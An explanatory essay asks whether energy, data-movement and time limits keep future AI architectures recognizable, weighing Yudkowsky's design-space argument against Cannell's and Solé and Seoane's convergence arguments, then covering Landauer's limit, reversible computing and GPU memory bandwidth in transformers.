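# Do physical and computational limits keep future AI designs recognizable?

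## The claim that AI designs will become alien, and the reply from shared limits

The architecture of a learning system is what its units compute, how they connect and how information flows between them. Both brains and the artificial neural networks behind current AI have architectures. People chose most of the AI architectures in use today, and a specialist can name the parts of each and explain what they do. Some writers expect that once AI systems design their own successors, the new architectures will drift so far from anything in biology or engineering that no human could make sense of them. Others expect little drift. They argue that any system that learns must use energy, move data and take time, that only a few designs do so efficiently, and that evolution and engineering have already found those designs.

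"Recognizable" is a vague word, and the two sides use even vaguer ones, such as "alien" and "brain-like". A workable definition is that a design is recognizable if someone who knows existing brains and machines could pick out its main parts and tell what each is for, even if they could not build the system or predict its behavior.

### The claim

The best-known version of the claim that AI designs will become alien comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, about the design space of minds, meaning the set of all possible designs for a mind. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. Humans and petunias share a common ancestor, and both have ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the chemical fuel of cells. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes depend on it that a mutation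 tends to break something. Two AI programs need not share any such inheritance.

Yudkowsky also argued from the number of possible minds. Even counting only minds that can be described in a trillion bits, there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion descriptions of that length, so a claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He concluded that people should distrust general statements about what "AIs" will be like.

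This argument is a sound warning against careless generalization but a weak forecast, because it considers how many designs are possible and leaves out how a designer searches among them. Most strings of a trillion bits describe no mind, and nobody expects a designer to pick one at random. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened discussion of the essay, one commenter distinguished all possible AI from the AI that a near-term human civilization could in practice discover. The second set can be small even if the first is boundless.

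The idea of a space of minds is older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, then treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. This proof also does little to settle whether AI designs will become alien, since one architecture can hold countless different learned programs.

Kevin Kelly, a writer at the technology magazine *Wired*, reached a similar view for different reasons. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) grants that some traits of human thinking will be common among minds, much as bilateral symmetry is common among animals, but he expects viable minds to have traits "far outside what we have evolved". His aliens differ from us mainly in what they can do. Kelly (2017) describes each mind as a bundle of abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations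 of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can, but is dim in other respects. A machine that picks one face out of three billion also has an unusual bundle of abilities, but its machinery could still be quite familiar.

Kelly suggests that people may need to invent intermediate intelligences to help design others "that we could not design alone". If this step is repeated a few times, the design process no longer depends on human understanding. Human designers stay close to what they know, partly because they must explain their work to one another, but an AI designer doesn't have to. The same thing happens faster in Yudkowsky's scenario, where an AI rewrites its own code.

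But a designer that is free to use strange architectures and wants a better successor will move towards them only if some are better than the known ones, which proponents of the reply deny.

### Neural networks, brains and their parts

A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units passing numbers to one another. Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, one of the two fullest versions of the reply, begin with the unit that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. It multiplies each input x by a number w, the weight of that connection, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

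output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights equal 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, which is logical AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1, which is OR. A negative weight lets one unit keep another from firing. McCulloch and Pitts showed that such units can form any logic circuit. Most modern networks replace the abrupt threshold with a more gradual function and arrange the units in layers, each feeding the next.

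Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the network examples, measures the error E in its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight w by −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. The architecture normally stays fixed, and the weights store what the network has learned.

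A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It turns a text into a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word, and relates them to one another through an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value flows to the first. This lets the network use a name to interpret a pronoun many words later. Layers of ordinary units then process the result, and a large model repeats the whole cycle dozens of times before predicting what comes next.

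The units in a brain are neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses. One neuron passes its signal to another at a junction called a synapse, and the strength of the synapse works roughly like a weight. *Brain Efficiency* (Jacob Cannell, 2022), the other full version of the reply, puts the number of synapses in an adult human brain at about 2 × 10¹⁴. Each synapse performs something like a multiplication, and it also stores its own strength and adjusts it with experience, so memory, computation and learning happen in one place. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most artificial networks keep the bulk of the weights in separate memory and must fetch them.

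### Two versions of the reply

In his essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, Cannell argues that if brains are already close to the physical limits for a learning machine, then efficient AI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like". (Neuromorphic hardware copies the brain's layout, especially the way it combines memory and computation.) A system with a much worse layout could not match the brain using similar resources, and no layout could be much better. Cannell argues that brains are in fact close to these limits. He estimates that the brain runs within about an order of magnitude of the energy limit for its size, a figure that *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes, and that it solves tasks such as vision in close to the fewest possible steps.

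He finds further support in the history of AI. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came to dominate the field, and he regards it as reverse engineering of the brain. Biological and technological evolution, he writes, "converge on similar solutions given the same constraints". He concludes that advanced AI would use computation and data much as brains do and would need something like an education, so people who want it to be safe would learn more from neuroscience and psychology than from abstract philosophy and mathematics.

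Cannell's thesis is narrower than its slogan. He considers only conventional machines, not exotic hardware. His claims about circuits cover tasks that mattered in evolution, like seeing, and he grants that the case against the brain is strong for multiplying large numbers. He also leaves out the efficiency of learned algorithms, such as the procedures people use to discover a theory in physics. This omission is serious for a forecast about self-improving systems, because learned procedures are among the easiest things for such a system to change.

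Solé and Seoane, who work on complex systems, reply to Kelly by name and contrast two views of evolution. In one, which they associate with the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, history is contingent, so a rerun would produce different minds. In the other, strong constraints lead separate lineages to the same solutions, as with the camera eye, which arose independently in several groups of animals. Solé and Seoane lean toward the second view and argue for "a limited repertoire of design principles" behind both evolved and artificial systems. These principles include threshold units like the one above, sensory processing in successive stages, efficient wiring, and a small set of dynamical patterns that recur in the activity of brains and networks. They expect such convergence to come from either a shared outside pressure or a mathematical constraint.

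Solé and Seoane differ most from Cannell in that physical efficiency is only part of their case. They also draw an analogy with the biologist Pere Alberch's work on malformed embryos. Alberch found that the deformities fall into orderly classes, even though natural selection does not shape embryos that fail. Solé and Seoane suggest that alien minds might be "deeply limited" in the same way.

Solé and Seoane are also more guarded than Cannell. They answer yes and no to the question of whether there are alien minds. Artificial systems need not follow biological paths, so their designs can differ from biology in many ways, but the limits should constrain autonomous agents more tightly, since these must act and survive in an uncertain world. They leave open whether transformers, which engineers had by then extended from language to vision, depart from the principles common to nervous systems.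 They also propose testing whether chips designed by machine learning keep certain wiring regularities that brains and human-designed chips share. If they did not, that would be a sign of a new kind of design.

### The reply as numbered premises

Neither essay lays out its argument in the following form, but together they supply the parts:

1. Every learning system pays for energy, data movement and time.
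2. These costs leave few efficient designs.
3. Independent searches, by evolution and by engineers, have landed on those designs.
4. Abler designers face the same costs, and those costs press them towards efficiency.

Therefore the designs of abler designers will be recognizable.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, although people disagree about how strict the limits are. The argument depends more on the second premise, which does not follow from the first. Limits rule out some designs but don't determine how many remain. The best of those designs form the efficient frontier, where no design can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. If energy were the only measure, there would be one best score, though quite different designs might tie for it. With several measures, the frontier is usually a range of compromises between, say, speed, energy and memory. One commenter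 under Cannell's essay wrote that the brain could be 99.9 percent efficient and "some totally different design" could be as well. Another compared birds with airplanes. Birds fly far on few calories, but an airplane is the better choice where jet fuel is cheap and the passenger is in a hurry.

A critic can object to the third premise in two ways. First, the searches may not have been fully independent. McCulloch and Pitts modeled their unit on the nerve cell, and engineers have borrowed from neuroscience ever since. Solé and Seoane attribute the likeness between brains and machines partly to convergence and partly to inspiration, and only convergence supports the premise. Second, the searches may have been incomplete. The conclusion follows only if they have found nearly all the efficient designs, or at least a fair sample of them. Evolution makes small changes to working animals, and engineers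 make changes to working machines, so both may have missed efficient designs that are very different from anything they started with.

The fourth premise combines a claim about physics with one about incentives. All designers face the same physics, at least if they use the same kind of hardware, but their incentives depend on prices. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that an energy bill of $2,000 a year for a human-level AI worker would be trivial, so its designer would have little reason to copy the brain's low energy use. Cannell has since agreed that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, but he holds that it becomes one for a superintelligence. A designer who wasted energy would still face limits on time and data movement. But a more capable designer is also better at searching for new designs, and greater pressure towards efficiency might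 lead it to parts of the frontier that nobody has reached.

Yudkowsky's claim and the reply can both be true, because a vast space of possible designs can have a small efficient region. The disagreement is about how many kinds of design lie on the efficient frontier, and how many of those kinds people already know.

### Four levels of likeness

"Brain-like" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. The table lists four levels at which two systems can be alike and compares a human brain with a transformer at each.

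| Level | What it covers | Human brain | Transformer on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware organization | Where memory and computation sit | Synapses store and compute in one place | Most weights sit in memory apart from the computing circuits |
| Architecture | What the units compute, how they connect, how information flows | Neurons with many feedback loops | A fixed series of layers, with attention across positions |
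| Learning rule | How experience changes the connections | Only partly understood; some synapses strengthen when the neurons they join fire together | Backpropagation of the output error |
| Learned representation | Which patterns of activity encode which features of the input | For example, neurons that respond to edges at a certain angle | For example, activity that encodes a word and its context |

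Vision shows that similarity at one of these levels need not imply similarity at another. Researchers trained convolutional networks, which scan an image in stages with small filters, to recognize objects, and found units whose activity correlated with activity in the human ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that identifies objects. The systems are therefore partly alike at the level of representation. The networks had learned by backpropagation, and Solé and Seoane explain that the plain form of that method would require an exact, symmetric return path to every synapse to carry the error back. Brains probably don't have such wiring. Some researchers have proposed looser versions that a brain might manage, and the match in activity doesn't settle whether brains use them. Much of the match may come from the images themselves, because edges are among their simplest and most prominent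 features and quite different learning rules could pick them up.

Hardware can also change without changing the architecture. A commenter on Cannell's essay imagined a chip that computes inside its memory, as synapses do, and runs the same AI software as before. The programmers would barely notice the change. The machine would be neuromorphic in Cannell's sense, but the software would still determine its architecture. Most of Cannell's physical argument concerns hardware, so it needs a further step linking hardware to architecture before it constrains the latter.

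Solé and Seoane's argument has a related difficulty. They cite birds and mammals, whose brains differ in structure but support similar behavior, as evidence that minds converge. But the same example is evidence against architectures staying recognizable, since it suggests that similar abilities can come from different structures.

### The separate argument from human text

Cannell also makes an argument against alien AI that does not depend on physical limits. It is based on distillation, in which engineers train one network on the inputs and outputs of another until the first imitates the second. People wrote most of the text on the internet, so it records some of the output of human minds, and Cannell argues that training a language model on it partly distills those minds. He credits this argument with predicting that language models would show human biases and limitations, and he calls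 the width of the space of possible minds irrelevant.

The argument from text concerns what a system learns, so its strength depends on where the training data come from. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and studied no human games, so the argument doesn't apply to its style of play. The argument from shared limits would still apply to its architecture, just as it does to a language model's. Conversely, a system with an architecture nobody recognizes could train on human writing and sound like a person, so human quirks in a chatbot are poor evidence that physics has kept its architecture near the brain's.

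## Energy limits on computation

Physics sets a clearer minimum for energy than for the other two resources in the reply's first premise. That minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which applies to every machine, whoever designs it. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claims that brains already run close to this minimum, but his critics argue that he uses the wrong one.

### The Landauer limit

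In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Take a memory that holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Erasing the bit means setting the memory to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy has dropped from k ln 2 to zero.
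3. By the second law, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and Q at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). The electronvolt is a smaller unit that physicists often use, equal to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

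*Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* starts from a confusion about the step from information to entropy. A memory that holds a 1 is in a definite state, so it is odd to say that it has entropy. The entropy in the derivation describes the probabilities of the two states. If a memory holds a 1 only a tenth of the time, its entropy is 0.33k instead of 0.69k, and a process built around those odds can erase it with less than half the usual energy. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that Landauer's formula covers the special case of two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. With other probabilities, the minimum energy is kT times the drop in entropy.

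*Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first experiment to measure the heat from erasing a single bit. Physicists used a laser to make two neighboring traps for a tiny bead, whose position represented 0 or 1, and tracked the bead as it moved between them. To erase such a bit, one lowers the barrier between the traps, tilts the energy so that the bead drifts to the 0 side, and raises the barrier again. The heat released can be close to kT ln 2 if this is done slowly, but the excess grows roughly in proportion to the speed.

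### Why ordinary circuits pay more

An ordinary chip stores a bit as electric charge and erases it by letting the charge drain away, which turns all the stored energy into heat. Designers cannot make that energy arbitrarily small, because random thermal motion sometimes pushes a bit into the wrong state. If an energy E separates the two states, the probability of this error is about e^(−E/kT). At E = kT ln 2 the probability is one half, so the bit is useless. At room temperature, it is about 2 percent for 0.1 eV and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 1 eV.

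Even at the last error rate, a large chip with ten billion transistors switching a billion times a second would produce more than a hundred errors every second. *Brain Efficiency* gives a much lower error rate at 1 eV, 10⁻²⁵, but by the formula above, a rate that low requires about 1.5 eV. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because a reliable bit in an ordinary circuit still takes around 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

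Cannell estimates that a GPU from 2021 moved a few hundred electrons per switch and used about two orders of magnitude more than the practical minimum energy, or about one order more if the minimum includes the wires. Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound. The estimates differ partly because Cannell starts from 1 eV and Wolpert from kT ln 2. The rest of the difference may come from comparing switches with arithmetic operations, each of which takes thousands of switches.

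A device can erase a bit without losing the full 1 eV. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* traces Cannell's figure to a paper by Michael Frank, a researcher on reversible computing. In the relevant section, Frank assumes that a device loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, but later in the paper he explains that a device can recover some of it. The barrier has to be high while the memory is storing something, but a suitable device can lower it before the erasure and recover energy in the process. A LessWrong user, DaemonicSigil, later worked through such a procedure in detail and concluded, in a summary posted to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, that Cannell's higher figure is "not a fully universal limit". However, the procedure is slow, and the machinery that moves the barrier also uses energy, which most such analyses leave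 out.

### How close the brain comes

Cannell estimates how much energy the brain uses per operation. Each of its 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses is active about once every two seconds, and he counts each event as one to ten operations, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. He takes the brain's power to be 10 watts, so each operation uses 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules.

Cannell then estimates the minimum energy for such an operation. He assumes the synapse's multiplication is analog, with the size of a current representing a number. A current of N charge carriers fluctuates randomly by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (equivalent to 8 bits) takes on the order of 256², or 65,000, carriers. Cannell's own calculation gives about 100,000. At a little over 0.06 eV per carrier, the multiplication needs at least 6,000 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain would then use 10 to 100 times the minimum energy.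 Cannell's summary that the brain is "at or within" an order of magnitude or so of the limit fits only the upper end of his range for operations per second.

According to the rebuttal, physics does not require multiplication to be analog. A digital machine that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and then discarded both inputs would erase at most 16 bits. With the Landauer limit rounded up to 0.02 eV per bit, the minimum energy for this is at most 0.32 eV. By that standard, the brain uses 200,000 to 2 million times the minimum.

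The table compares these two estimates with two intermediate cases. The last column gives a range because it is uncertain how many operations the brain performs.

| What the operation must be | Minimum energy | Brain's energy use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Analog multiplication, 8-bit precision | 6,000 eV | 10 to 100 |
| Analog multiplication, 5-bit precision | about 94 eV | about 700 to 7,000 |
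| 16 reliable erasures in an ordinary circuit, at 1 eV each | 16 eV | about 4,000 to 40,000 |
| 16 erasures at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | 200,000 to 2 million |

The 5-bit case matters because direct measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, put their average precision at around 5 bits. Each added bit of precision doubles the number of levels and quadruples the number of carriers, so dropping three bits cuts the minimum by a factor of 64. Cannell replies that synapses vary widely, that the most precise ones account for most of the energy, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

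Assuming only 16 reliable erasures understates the energy that digital hardware needs. A real multiplier contains many gates and wires, and an ordinary one erases bits at every gate. By Cannell's count, 8 bits is near the precision at which digital multipliers start to do better than analog ones, so a conventional digital chip would not get far below 6,000 eV either. To reach 0.32 eV, a machine would have to erase only its two inputs, and do it slowly, which no conventional computer does. The two sides therefore differ by a factor of almost 20,000 without disagreeing about any measurement of the brain.

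A commenter in the prize thread objected more directly that synapses seem too wasteful to be near any limit. Each spike releases some 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane, and the cell must later pump all of them back. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it also multiplies, learns and amplifies the signal. He agreed that if it only computed a logical AND, it would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude. He had also found that the number of carriers in his calculation matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane. The commenter replied that none of this explained why the job needs 10,000 molecules. The match with the ion count doesn't explain it either. It suggests that a synapse has about as many carriers as an 8-bit analog multiplier would, but doesn't show that thinking requires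 8-bit analog multipliers.

Wolpert approached the question without assuming what synapses compute. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had divided the brain's power, which he took as 20 watts, by Landauer's bound of kT ln 2 per bit erased, and got a maximum of about 10²² bit erasures a second. Wolpert accepted this as a rough ceiling but expected the true number to be far smaller, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. A paper he co-wrote found that ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, are only about two orders of magnitude above the bound. He expected neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes, but said he didn't know.

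The brain's energy use is probably several orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, as both Wolpert's expectation and the rebuttal suggest. Cannell's smaller gap depends on comparing the brain only with conventional devices that do what he thinks a synapse does.

### Whether wires must lose energy

Cannell's second argument concerns wiring instead of synapses. Wiring takes up most of the volume of a brain or a chip. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and each tile uses 0.1 to 1 eV to copy a bit to the next. A millimeter holds a million tiles, so sending one bit that far would take roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Wires on real chips fall in this range. The brain has about a billion meters of fibers carrying about 10 bits a second, which by the same rule would need about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts at lower reliability. Estimates of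 the power the brain uses for signaling are near this range, so Cannell concludes that its wiring is also close to the limit.

The critics reject the rule because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. The rebuttal gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts that light in an optical fiber and current in a superconductor also carry signals with little or no loss, but he considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections on a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future.

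The remaining case is ordinary metal wires. Steven Byrnes, a physicist whose argument appears in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, considers a wire 100 micrometers long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in under a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire at once. Because the supposed tiles never hold different bits, no tile overwrites another's contents, and Landauer's argument does not apply.

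Another participant, spxtr, found a real wire that breaks the rule, a rigid coaxial cable sold in a catalog. It loses about 90 percent of a 5 gigahertz signal over 100 meters. With 1 watt going in, and allowing for thermal noise in the cable, its capacity according to information theory is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by the capacity and the length gives around 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, more than a hundred times below Cannell's lower figure. The capacity is a theoretical maximum that a real receiver might not reach. The cable is also too thick to fit inside a chip, but a universal limit has to hold for thick cables too.

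Another explanation for why the tile model predicted the losses on real chips so well is that engineers drive the wires at the voltage transistors need to switch reliably, around half a volt. Considering the wire alone, a signal of about a millivolt would stand out clearly from the noise. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage 500-fold would cut the energy by a factor of 250,000, if anyone could mass-produce switches that respond to a millivolt or tiny converters that step the voltage up. That is a very hard engineering problem, but thermodynamics does not rule out solving it.

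### The answer about conventional computers

In the discussion under the rebuttal, Cannell said that his claim had always been about conventional computers, which erase information as they compute, and agreed that he should have said so more often. He thought this narrower claim was enough because he was arguing against a scenario in which an AI running on ordinary GPUs rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more efficient within days, without exotic hardware.

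This is a fair defense of his original purpose, but it does less to support the reply about alien designs, which concerns designers much more capable than today's engineers, working at any time in the future. According to the rebuttal, the claim treats a judgment about engineering as if it were as secure as thermodynamics, which has outlived several revolutions in physics. The claim that nobody will ever build wiring with negligible losses assumes that optical and superconducting connections will stay impractical and that nobody will invent a third kind.

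The prize for checking Cannell's analysis ended in 2023 without a formal verdict. Its organizer, a self-described layman, awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the rule on a cable. Cannell put up part of the money. The organizer judged whether contributions made new and substantive technical arguments, so a winning argument was not necessarily correct. He had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but by the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

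### Computers that avoid erasing

The biggest way around Cannell's limit would be a computer that rarely erases information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, three different input pairs could have produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, one such gate takes bits a and b and returns a and a second bit that is 1 only when a and b differ. Running these two outputs through the gate again restores a and b. Engineers can in principle build a circuit for any calculation from reversible gates, some of them with three inputs.

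Intermediate results pile up during a calculation, and erasing them at the end would use as much energy as erasing them along the way. Charles Bennett began to study this problem in 1973, in the line of work that *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* reviews. His solution is to run the calculation, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the intermediate results. Later researchers found ways to use less memory by taking more time.

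Wolpert doubts that any of this gets around Landauer's bound. Reusing the machine requires clearing whatever it stored, including the old input, and he thinks that cancels the savings. Bennett's backward run answers part of this objection, because it clears the intermediate results without erasing them. Suppose a program takes 1,000 bits of input and performs a billion gate operations. An ordinary circuit erases information at almost every gate, whereas a reversible one needs to erase only the input and, eventually, the answer. Wolpert's point holds for the job as a whole, since no machine can go below the bound set by the overall drop in entropy. But ordinary circuits are so far above that bound that a reversible machine could still save a great deal of energy. It would have to run slowly, because friction and electrical resistance still turn energy into heat when the steps go quickly.

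Superconducting circuits remove most of the resistance but need cooling, which also requires a minimum amount of energy. At 30 kelvin, a tenth of room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is also a tenth as large. Moving the resulting heat to room-temperature surroundings takes at least nine times that energy, so the minimum total is the same as at room temperature. Any savings have to come from lower losses in wires and switches.

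Thermodynamic computing makes use of thermal noise, whereas a conventional chip spends energy suppressing it, even when its program then needs random numbers. Noise moves a thermodynamic circuit among its possible states, whose energies are set so that the circuit visits each state as often as the program requires. The rebuttal applies the same physics in considering whether synapses might need their noise. Taking in a random bit from the surroundings is the reverse of erasing one and can return energy. If the brain's noise is useful, the minimum energy for a synapse is lower than Cannell's figure, and the brain is further from that minimum.

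It is unclear whether such machines can compete with ordinary chips. Cannell wrote that hardly anyone was working on reversible computing besides Frank and some graduate students, and that engineers had not agreed it was viable. Wolpert said in 2020 that most statistical physicists regarded it as a non-starter. Both remarks are several years old and describe interest in the field, so they are weak evidence about what engineers can build in 2026 and even weaker evidence about what a far more capable designer could build.

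### From energy to design

If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, and the brain performs each synaptic operation with close to the least possible energy, then no conventional machine could perform the same operations using much less energy. But a machine that did the brain's work in some other way would not have to perform those operations.

A comment under the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* explains the gap by comparing synaptic operations with FLOPS, the usual measure of a computer's speed. A machine rated at a million FLOPS can add or multiply a million pairs of numbers each second, by whatever internal method. A count of synaptic operations describes the brain's particular internal method. The commenter cites Carlsmith's report on the computing power needed to match the brain, and the report cautions that "the most efficient ways of performing tasks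 need not resemble the brain's ways". The energy a task takes is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations, and the Landauer limit does not determine how many operations the task needs. An algorithm that needed a thousandth of the operations would save as much energy as hardware a thousand times more efficient.

An energy budget also doesn't determine a machine's layout. *Brain Efficiency* itself says that a 10-watt machine can have an enormous memory and run slowly, like a brain, or have a small memory and run about a million times faster. Cannell argues that the slow machine is the better learner because a learner must store its experience. That may be true, but it is a premise about learning. His case for placing memory next to computation likewise depends on the energy spent fetching weights, and therefore on how much data a given method has to move. Whether either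 argument would matter to a designer with plenty of cheap power depends on economics.

Cooling shows how much the extra premises can change the result. Heat leaves a machine through its surface. A GPU gives off close to a million watts per square meter, so engineers keep it thin and flat and attach fans. By Cannell's estimate, the brain gives off only about a thousand, so it can be a solid three-dimensional mass. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But his formula was for an object that loses heat only by radiation, and critics pointed out that blood cools the brain and heat sinks cool chips. He replied that he had meant the temperature without active cooling. One commenter drew the more modest conclusion that brains are as large as they are partly because cooling takes a lot of an animal's resources. A data center can pump coolant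 at a rate no animal could, so its designer could choose a different shape under the same thermodynamics.

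## The cost of moving data

On most AI chips, moving numbers to the arithmetic circuits takes more energy and time than the arithmetic itself. A GPU fetches most of its weights from memory a few centimeters away. *Brain Efficiency* gives figures for a rough comparison. A wire on a real chip uses around 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to carry one bit one millimeter, so moving an 8-bit weight 3 centimeters uses about 24 picojoules. A GPU from 2021 performed up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on about 300 watts, or 0.3 picojoules each. Fetching a weight therefore took about 80 times as much energy as an operation that used it. Wires in today's chips lose this much energy, though physics may not require it, as Cannell's critics argued.

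Processors wait for data because only so many wires fit between the processor and the memory. This limits memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between the two per second. Distance adds little delay, since a signal covers 3 centimeters in less than a billionth of a second. According to Cannell, when engineers halve the size of a chip's parts, four times as many transistors fit in the same area but at best twice as many wires to outside memory. The capacity for arithmetic has therefore tended to grow faster than memory bandwidth. Engineers now stack memory chips right beside the processor to make room for more wires, which helps but hasn't closed the gap.

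### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate which of the two will hold up a program with the roofline rule, named after the shape of its graph. A chip can fetch the next data while it computes on the present data, so the slower activity sets the pace:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Nvidia's B200, a GPU that AI companies installed in large numbers in 2025, can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from memory and perform about 4.5 quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. When it runs a language model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, it uses every weight once per token (a word or piece of a word), for one multiplication and one addition. Those 140 billion operations take 0.03 milliseconds, but reading the 70 billion bytes takes 8.75 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

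The remedy is to serve many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's text, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users (the batch size) while the time spent reading weights stays the same.

| Batch size | Arithmetic (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 8.75 | 114 | 114 |
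| 32 | 1.0 | 8.75 | 114 | 3,700 |
| 281 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 114 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 8.75 | 32 | 32,000 |

Up to a batch of about 281, extra users add almost no delay. Beyond that, computing is the bottleneck and everyone waits longer. In general, the crossover is at a batch of (peak speed ÷ bandwidth) × (bytes per weight ÷ 2). Real systems reach neither the peak speed nor the full bandwidth. The table also leaves out the stored text of each conversation, and including it would change the result a great deal.

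### Models that move fewer bytes

Using low-precision numbers is the simplest way to reduce the traffic. With 4-bit weights, the model above would take half as long to read. The B200 also does 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit, so the crossover stays at 281 users, but each user gets tokens twice as fast. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which stores most of its 117 billion weights at 4.25 bits each, so it fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single older GPU.

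Another approach is to use only some of the weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus one that every token uses. This means far fewer weights to read for a single user, but it makes reuse harder for a large service, because each of the 256 experts processes only about one token in 32. By the same formula, the batch has to reach about 9,000 tokens before the experts' arithmetic takes as long as fetching their weights.

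The stored text has had the most effect on the architecture. A transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones and keeps their keys and values in memory to avoid computing them again. Each user's text is different, so users in the same batch can't share this store. It is large because each layer performs attention in many parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

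Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. A key or a value is a list of 128 numbers, so if every head stored its own keys and values, each position in the text would add 32,768 numbers per layer. Llama instead uses grouped-query attention, in which 16 heads share one set of keys and values, so it stores a sixteenth as many numbers. DeepSeek-V3 also has 128 heads per layer but uses latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one list of 576 numbers per position. Learned multiplications then recover each head's keys and values from that list.

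| Form of attention | Numbers stored per position and layer | Whole model, per position | A text of 100,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, if every head kept its own | 32,768 | 8.3 megabytes | 826 gigabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grouped-query | 2,048 | 516 kilobytes | 52 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent | 576 | 70 kilobytes | 7 gigabytes |

The table assumes two bytes per number. In the last two columns, DeepSeek-V3's store is about a seventh the size of Llama's. Having only 61 layers roughly halves the store, and keeping fewer numbers per layer shrinks it by a further factor of 3.6. At 8 trillion bytes a second, reading the store for one new token takes about 6.5 milliseconds per user in Llama and 0.9 in DeepSeek-V3.

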